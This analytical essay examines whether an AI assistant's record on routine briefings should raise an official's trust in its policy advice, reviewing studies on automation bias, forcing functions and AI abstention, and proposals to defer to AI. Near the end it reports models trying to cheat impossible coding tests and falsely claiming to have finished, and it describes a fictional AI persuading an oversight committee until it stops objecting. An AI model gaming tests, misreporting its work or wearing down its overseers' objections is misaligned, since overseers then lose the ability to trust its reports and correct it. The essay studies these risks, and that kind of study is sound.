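The official would do better to be wary of the assistant's policy recommendation while still trusting its briefings. If she trusted the assistant less in everything, she would spend hours checking briefings that are almost always right. Some conditions already discussed might help, such as automation whose reliability varies and separate voices for separate functions. Researchers have tested several other measures, but mostly to reduce overreliance in general, not to stop trust from spreading between tasks.

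### Specific trust or general distrust

The table gives made-up rates at which people might accept an assistant's advice. In this example, each of the three measures cuts acceptance of wrong policy advice from 75 to 55 percent.

| | Right briefings | Wrong briefings | Right policy advice | Wrong policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 95% | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Lowers trust everywhere | 75% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
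| Lowers trust in policy advice only | 95% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Helps people spot errors | 95% | 70% | 80% | 55% |

To distinguish general distrust from skill at spotting errors, a study has to track how often people accept right advice, because general distrust makes them reject a fifth of the good briefings they used to accept. The two would look the same in a study that tracked only how often people accept wrong policy advice and wrong briefings. A study that tracked only wrong policy advice could not tell these measures apart.

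A full test therefore needs right and wrong advice on both kinds of task. None of the experiments described below includes all four combinations, so each leaves some doubt about whether trust became more specific or just lower.

### Practice with failures

Letting people see a system fail before it matters can correct what they have learned from its good record. Researchers in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm and diagnoses the fault, and the operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels and flow rates. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In this line of research, people who had never experienced a failure were more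 inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, asked whether a lesson about one function carries over to another. They warned all participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training. In a later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the people who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice this miss in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training.

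The same practice did not measurably change how people treated the diagnoses. Both groups looked up about 60 percent of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong one, 74 percent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

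This is good evidence that people can lower their trust in one function without lowering it in the others. It fits poorly with the gauge experiments, in which people treated several aids as a group. The results may differ because an alarm and a diagnosis call for different actions, whereas two gauges don't. Bahner and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect on the diagnoses, since their analysis included only 23 people.

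If the official's department trained her on ten bad briefings, she might learn to check briefings more carefully but still trust the policy advice as much as before.

The effect of a failure can last for at least a couple of hours. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students use a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who hadn't seen an early failure followed the later wrong diagnosis (20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had (5 percent). The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The students who had seen an early failure also kept checking more of the relevant information, 97 percent against 92, without taking significantly longer.

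These error rates cover only the wrong diagnosis, so someone who rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly. The extra checking suggests that participants did something better than reject everything, since a check can confirm a diagnosis as well as refute it. But five of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. These results are compatible with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate".

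To teach the official the same lesson about policy, a trainer would need recommendations that are known to be wrong. The trainer could plant a misread statute or a cost estimate that doesn't add up. This would teach her to look for those kinds of errors, but a recommendation can be free of them and still be wrong about what the policy will do.

### Committing to an answer first

People may also accept advice because they never work out what they would have thought without it. Cognitive forcing functions make them stop and think before they accept it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the approach comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

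*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three quarters of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing its suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

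When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64 percent of choices in the comparison groups and 48 percent with the forcing designs. The share of correct choices on these questions rose from 8 to 27 percent with forcing, but people who had no AI got 49 percent right. Across all questions, accuracy hardly changed, at 56 percent in the comparison groups and 57 percent with forcing.

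Those figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on questions where the AI was right, from roughly 72 to 67 percent, because it raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong but by only 1 point overall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also reports that the forcing designs reduced reliance on both correct and wrong suggestions. The designs produced some general distrust, but less than the drop in overreliance alone might suggest.

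Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If a is its accuracy, the change in the user's accuracy, in percentage points, is

19 × (1 − a) − 5 × a = 19 − 24a

This is positive when the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. At the made-up accuracies used earlier, forcing would make the official lose 4.5 points on briefings (a = 0.98) and gain 4.6 on policy questions (a = 0.60). The exact numbers mean little, because picking carbohydrates is not much like either task. But the arithmetic shows how a measure that lowers reliance indiscriminately can still help if the department applies it only to decisions where the assistant is weak.

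Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the comparison designs (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A department that chose its software by user satisfaction could easily pick a design that works poorly in those cases.

It is less clear that the benefit came from committing to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, only one of which involved commitment. Holbrook's participants also gave their own answer first, and most still changed it when a robot answering at random disagreed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

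Still, prior commitment has an advantage for strategic questions because it works without a known answer. Before she opens the assistant, the official can write down how likely she thinks the policy is to succeed, her reasons, and what would change her mind. This records her judgment before the recommendation can influence it. If she estimates the likelihood again after reading the recommendation, the difference shows how far it moved her. If the same recommendation moves longtime users by 20 percentage points and randomly chosen newcomers by 8, that is a warning sign of spillover, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

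### Reliability figures, confidence and evidence

A department could also tell users directly how reliable the assistant is on each kind of task. A single overall figure, like the one Lu and Yin's participants relied on, would mostly describe briefings. Separate entries would be more honest:

- Briefings: 50 checked, 50 correct.
- Policy recommendations: 3 made, 0 with a known outcome.

The briefing entry requires somebody to have checked the answers, but the policy entry doesn't, because "0 with a known outcome" is true and useful without any checking. People may still ignore the separation between entries. In a study by Geels and colleagues, participants largely treated four aids as one system even after receiving separate feedback on each.

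Finer detail does not guarantee good calibration either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the AI's training images. People's calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases, and which set of cases they saw mattered much more than what the researchers had told them beforehand. Everyone saw the reliability scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores helped. Participants also had difficulty separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, which makes it harder to measure specific trust with a survey.

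Confidence displays are meant to help people tell good answers from bad ones within a task. In the meal experiment, one comparison design showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better with it than with an explanation alone. Steyvers and colleagues had more success matching a model's wording to its confidence, but Ibrahim and colleagues caution that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier systems that made simple predictions.

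Showing people the evidence shifts their attention from the adviser to the claim. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the documents behind the verdict with one click. Participants overwhelmingly rated these documents as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain.

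They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. This is only a correlation, but it is a concern for the official, because 300 good briefings may have led her to read the AI's reasoning and skip the sources. Easy access matters too. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sources were links to outside pages, and people opened at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

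An official can use documents to check whether a law says what the assistant claims, but not whether a policy will work. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Checking a forecast of a policy's effects takes about as much work as making one, so an explanation of the forecast probably won't help the official much.

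### Systems that decline to answer

An assistant could avoid giving some bad advice by declining to answer, which would leave the official with no recommendation to overrely on. But each refusal might also make the assistant seem more careful and so raise her trust in the answers it does give, which would be spillover from the declined questions to the rest.

An assistant that declines some questions could warrant more trust on the ones it answers. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right. If it declines the 20 it is least sure of, and would have got 10 of those right, it gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 87.5 percent. If it declines 20 at random, its accuracy on the rest stays at about 80 percent, and users should trust it no more than before.

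In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before seeing an AI's advice. For one group, the AI withheld advice on a random two of the third to sixth decisions and displayed "No advice available". The researchers had told this group that the AI gives advice when it judges its input to be beneficial. The other group got advice every time. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and nobody ever learned whether any of the advice was right.

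The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. The roughly 30 percent who rated their financial skills highest accepted later advice 53 percent of the time from the AI that sometimes declined to answer, compared with 38 percent from the AI that always answered. Everyone else accepted it 68 percent of the time from the AI that sometimes declined and 73 percent from the one that always answered, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the refusals.

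This looks like the feared spillover of trust, but the self-rated experts' reliance changed without a significant rise in their reported confidence in the AI's recommendations. Refusals also seem to have prevented a decline in willingness to accept the AI's corrections more than they increased it. When self-rated experts started with a wrong answer, those whose AI always advised became less willing to accept its correction as the session went on (57 percent early, 41 percent later), while those whose AI sometimes declined stayed about as willing (61 and 67 percent).

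Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to lower mental effort, since experts who receive less advice have less to reconcile with their own views. But they estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference, so most of it remains unexplained.

The higher acceptance looks like an improvement because all the advice in this experiment was correct. Refusals may have helped confident people recognize good advice, or they may have made them easier to mislead. Giving wrong advice on the last two decisions would help show which, since acceptance would stay at 38 percent in the first case and rise to 53 percent in the second. The official probably considers herself an expert, so either effect could apply to her.

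In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's responses to 18 general questions, including some wrong answers. Depending on the group, the AI declined none, two or four of the questions. Refusals did not change participants' accuracy ratings for its other answers, or how well they told right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that refusals don't increase trust in an AI's other answers, but the study measured ratings, and the finance experiment shows that people can rely on advice more without saying they trust it more.

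The main drawback was that people were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when the AI declined two questions, but did not help significantly when it declined four. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on user preferences could end up rewarding guesses.

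People who work on policy may be more tolerant of an AI that says it doesn't know. In interviews for *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for policy and development research, most participants welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work. One called it "half of the answer". Another said that if it happened too often, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A refusal doesn't protect anyone if the official then turns to a less cautious chatbot.

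A refusal is also an unreliable sign of what a model can do. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that declined questions when "Unknown" was one of the options. Without that option, they got about 66 percent of the same questions right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their explanations for declining were nearly always that the questions were unanswerable. So the official can't assume that an assistant will decline the questions it would get wrong.

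### Measures for questions without known answers

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most research on overreliance comes from fields with clear standards for a right answer. This limits its use to the official. For irreversible policy decisions, nobody can supply the known failures needed for failure training or the graded answers needed for accuracy figures. Nor can anyone confirm that the system is right more often when its confidence is high, which confidence displays and selective refusals both depend on.

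The department could replace selective refusal with a simple rule that the assistant summarizes evidence on irreversible policies but never recommends one. This rule requires no estimate of when the assistant would be wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even cognitive forcing revolves around the machine's recommendation. In an alternative called evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. The official would lose any good recommendations the assistant might have made, and its choice of evidence could still mislead her.

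Independent review also works without a known answer, but the independence is easy to lose. Suppose the assistant recommends approving a policy, and such recommendations are right 60 percent of the time. A reviewer who has not seen the recommendation would approve 80 percent of good policies and 50 percent of bad ones. When reviewer and assistant agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 71 percent

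If the reviewer reads the recommendation first and accepts 95 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the bad ones, the figure is only 61 percent. A colleague who has used the same assistant for the same months may bring the same inflated trust to the review, and a second copy of the model would probably repeat many of its mistakes. The department should choose a reviewer who does not use the assistant for routine work, and withhold the assistant's recommendation until the reviewer has reached a view.

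Requiring two independent reviewers to agree would raise the chance of being right to 79 percent but would block 36 percent of the good policies.

People can use prior commitment, separate records and independent review for strategic questions, but to show that these methods tie trust more closely to the type of decision, researchers need advice they know to be right or wrong. They could use forecasting questions that resolve within a few months, or policy analyses with planted flaws. Success in these tests would be encouraging, but people may treat advice on such checkable questions differently from advice on a decision whose outcome they will never be able to judge.

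## The case for and against building trust in AI strategy advisers step by step

Some people who work on AI safety want decision-makers to rely on AI for strategic choices that nobody can check. Several would expand AI's role in stages, bootstrapping trust as the official did but on a much larger scale.

### Proposals for relying on AI judgment

Ryan Greenblatt makes the case for the most extensive reliance on AI in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* He uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He expects deferring to become harder to avoid as AI improves, because people who insist on using their own judgment will fall behind. He thinks deferring in a rush is probably the best option if there is no time for anything safer, but he considers it hugely risky and would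 much rather gain more time.

Greenblatt does not think good routine work is enough. The AIs would also need sound judgment in areas with little or no feedback, and they would have to apply it faithfully to work that people can't check. Since nobody can test this directly, he proposes testing how far good behavior generalizes. For example, developers could train an AI with weak supervision on short tasks, then grade it on longer ones using better, more expensive supervision. If supervision quality made little difference, they would have some reason to expect good behavior on tasks that nobody can supervise. They could also ask the AI to reproduce unpublished research, or to make progress in a field that experts know well but developers kept out of its training data.

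These tests would be better grounds for trust than 300 briefings because they measure how well performance on checkable work carries over to uncheckable work. But Greenblatt doesn't expect them to provide high assurance, and he thinks strategic decisions are especially hard to test with historical examples. If the AIs were ready for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices for a while, deliberately limiting their trust in the AIs to other work.

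In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe a staged plan inspired by proposals from Carlsmith, Clymer and Leike. AI agents start with work such as running experiments to make AI systems safer. Each generation then helps assess whether the next is safe, and people hand over more of the research as the agents improve. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith tries to address this problem through the order of the stages. Agents would first automate the empirical research that people can check, and people would use the results to test the agents' more conceptual work.

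The proposal closest to the official's situation comes from the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but should take over big-picture planning only after making good low-stakes decisions, such as those involved in running a company. It also calls for a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. A company's results would be better evidence of an AI's judgment than its summaries. But during the consultation period, people would be judging the AI's advice on the largest questions after watching it succeed at smaller ones, so spillover could mislead them.

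Others want AI to advise rather than decide. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* predicts that advisers with reliable, shared methods for finding the truth could identify threats to humanity's survival and help people coordinate a response. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Goldhaber, bases trust on honest, well-calibrated reasoning, which developers would test for directly. The post warns that developers might train away an adviser's concerns about AI, or that the adviser might tell users what they want to hear. In Lee and See's terms, trusting an adviser for its reasoning is trust in a process, which people can easily extend from one task to another. One reader objected that AI becomes superhuman where data and feedback are plentiful, as in math and coding, but lags in philosophy and long-term strategy. If so, an adviser's good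 reasoning about code would be weak evidence that it reasons well about policy.

A small comparison in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, suggests that AI assistants do little to alert users to the difference between routine and high-stakes advice. A researcher wrote four scenarios and compared the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice they should ideally give. In one, the head of an AI company asks what to do when the safety team recommends a pause because it can't rule out that the latest model is deceptive. The assistants mostly produced detailed strategic analysis. They rarely mentioned the executive's likely biases or questioned how the decision was being made.

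This work took a couple of days, and the researcher did the ratings. Still, an assistant that handles a momentous question like any other request doesn't alert its user that the task has changed. Forethought's draft guidelines would have the assistant point out when a decision is unusually consequential and ask whether the user should make it quickly or alone.

### The argument from spillover

The argument against building trust in stages has four premises:

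1. Success on routine tasks raises people's trust in an AI adviser.
2. Some of that trust carries over to strategic questions.
3. The outcomes of strategic decisions do not correct it.
4. As a result, decision-makers check strategic advice less than they should.

There is good evidence that routine success affects trust. People were worse at monitoring automation after less than half an hour without a failure, and students who knew that an assistant had been right four times were more easily persuaded by its fifth answer, which was wrong. Some people trust AI highly from the start, so success may only keep their trust from falling. The argument would still hold, because their trust would be higher than if they had seen the assistant make mistakes.

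The claim that trust carries over to strategic questions is the weakest of the four. The experiments make some carryover likely, but its size is very uncertain. Biswas and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 11 points could partly or wholly reflect distrust after bad performance, and the study with familiar and obscure animals lasted about 14 minutes. None of these experiments followed people through months of good routine work by an AI to a strategic decision.

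Even a small carryover could matter if many people use the same assistant. Suppose 1,000 officials receive a strategic recommendation, and 400 of them would skip an independent review. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 10 extra points of trust were associated with 20 percent higher odds of letting the AI answer. If the odds of skipping a review rise at the same rate, a 5-point spillover would increase the number who skip it from 400 to about 422. If 40 percent of the recommendations are wrong, about 9 more wrong ones would go unreviewed. That is a modest increase, but it would matter a great deal if any of those nine decisions were catastrophic.

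The claim that misplaced trust goes uncorrected is well supported for irreversible, one-off decisions. An outcome that nobody can interpret can't change a reasonable person's view of the adviser, and students who never learned that an assistant had been wrong were hardly more wary of it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science often recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose the mistakes. This works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. It could fail for AI safety, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. But some strategic advice can be checked quickly. An official who asks an adviser how a rival government will respond to a new tariff may know within weeks whether the prediction was right.

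Moderate evidence suggests that people will check AI advice too little. Radiologists and doctors did worse when the AI's advice was wrong, even on the kind of work they do every day. Feeling responsible may not help much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take back control. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong. However, Claude Code users approved nearly every small step but rejected 39 percent of plans, so people may keep checking large proposals after they stop checking small ones. These results concern trust in the system for the task at hand, and they don't show that trust gained on a different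 task has the same effect.

People could also rely too much on strategic advice without any spillover. The participants in the drone experiment deferred to a robot with no track record, and someone who underestimates how hard a policy question is will trust the answer too much on the first day. An agency that skipped the routine stage and brought in a new system just for strategy would lose the evidence from routine work and might still get the overreliance. The spillover argument better supports keeping the routine stage and testing the people as well as the AI before each expansion, to find out whether experienced users can still reject bad advice of the new kind.

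### Staff, distrust and wasted advice

Governments and AI laboratories rarely leave a major decision to one person advised by a chatbot. They have staff who can object, advisers who compete with one another, and formal reviews. Most of the experiments described here gave one person one adviser, so they did not test whether these safeguards catch bad advice. The *Royal Majesty* shows that safeguards can fail: several officers and an hourly procedure missed an error when everyone took the position from the same GPS receiver. But it is a single case, and people study it because the safeguards failed, whereas a review that stops a bad decision usually leaves no accident to investigate.

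Consulting rival AI advisers may add less assurance than it seems to. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems' mistakes may be more correlated than people's because the systems share training data and methods. Suppose three advisers are each right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are right 93 percent of the time when all three agree. Now suppose that on half of the questions they all give the same answer because they learned it from the same data. When all three agree, they are right only 76 percent of the time, little better than one adviser alone.

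Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice. The remaining mistakes are therefore mostly the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Planting errors in recommendations would test a department's review only if those errors were similarly hard to notice.

Leaders may also distrust AI on large questions, even if it has done well on small ones. Researchers have partly tested this. In surveys, people report less trust in AI when more is at stake. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* summarizes two studies in which people preferred human experts to AI, more strongly in health care than in finance. Yet they updated their judgments similarly in response to AI in both areas. Distrust may decrease with use, since Horowitz and Kahn found aversion to AI advice among the people with the least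 experience with AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most leaders to hand off trust to AIs too early and decisions too late. Its draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* defines handing off trust as putting an AI in a position where it could seriously harm people if it chose to. Leaders hand off decisions when the AI decides in practice, even if a person still signs off.

This is a forecast rather than a test, but the distinction shows a gap in the reply about distrust. A leader can insist on making every decision and still approve whatever the AI proposes. In one of the draft's fictional examples, an oversight committee stops raising objections because the AI has always persuaded its members that they were wrong. They defer because of their experience with strategic advice itself, so keeping trust specific to the type of decision would not have prevented this.

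A third reply is that too little trust would waste good advice. If Goldhaber is right that AI advisers could warn of a catastrophe in time, ignoring them could be the worst mistake. On this view, spillover happens but isn't always harmful. Suppose the official would expect the policy advice to be right 60 percent of the time without the briefings, and expects 65 percent because of them. The spillover makes her estimate more accurate if the advice is right 75 percent of the time, but less accurate if it is right 50 percent of the time.

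Researchers have measured the harm from distrust only where they knew the odds of success. The German students who avoided the better algorithm for serious services reduced their own chances. Nobody can make the same calculation for strategic advice without knowing how often it is right. Even where spillover offsets excessive distrust, it adds the same 5 points to good and bad recommendations, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

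### What the 300 briefings are worth

The official has to decide how much of her experience bears on this recommendation. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) ties justified trust to an assistant's competence and its alignment (roughly, whether it acts as it should toward its user and others). Her briefings contain some evidence of both, but it is uneven.

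| Part of the record | Value as evidence about the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Dates, figures and quotations she has checked | Good evidence that similar facts in it are right |
| Times the assistant admitted it couldn't find something | Some evidence that it would admit a missing fact, but less that it would admit doubtful judgment |
| Predictions whose results she now knows, such as whether a bill would pass | Some evidence of judgment, if there are enough of them |
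| Clear prose and a familiar layout | Almost none |
| Judgment of unprecedented choices | None, because she never asked for any |

Candor about uncertainty is the easiest of these to overrate. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Newer models may behave better, but the official can't tell from her assistant's record whether it does, since routine summaries rarely require an assistant to admit that it can't do the job.

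A made-up calculation shows what the factual part of the record is worth. Suppose the recommendation depends on ten factual claims. If all ten are right, it has a 65 percent chance of being right, because the assistant's judgment could still be wrong. If any claim is wrong, it is no better than a coin toss. Before the briefings, she would have given each claim a 90 percent chance of being right. Now she gives each 98 percent. If errors in the claims are independent, the chance that the recommendation is right is

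before: 0.9¹⁰ × 0.65 + (1 − 0.9¹⁰) × 0.5 ≈ 55%

after: 0.98¹⁰ × 0.65 + (1 − 0.98¹⁰) × 0.5 ≈ 62%

The briefings therefore justify about 7 percentage points more trust in the recommendation. More briefings could raise the figure to 65 percent at most, because they don't test the assistant's judgment. But if each claim takes five minutes to check, she could check all ten in 50 minutes. If they are all correct, she reaches 65 percent without relying on the briefings.

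That leaves the judgment, and she has almost no record to go on. At 65 percent, she is far short of the 91 percent she would need to approve the policy if wrongly approving it did ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. She should get an independent review, or postpone the decision if waiting is safe. If she can do neither, she should reject the policy, however good the briefings were.

The official's own opinion may not be a very independent check on the assistant's recommendation. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every decision but bases them all on an AI's briefings. The official may have learned much of what she knows about this policy from the assistant, which chose which objections to include. If she agrees with the recommendation, that could be because of the same 300 briefings, and she could be following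 the assistant's advice even if she ignored the last paragraph of the page.
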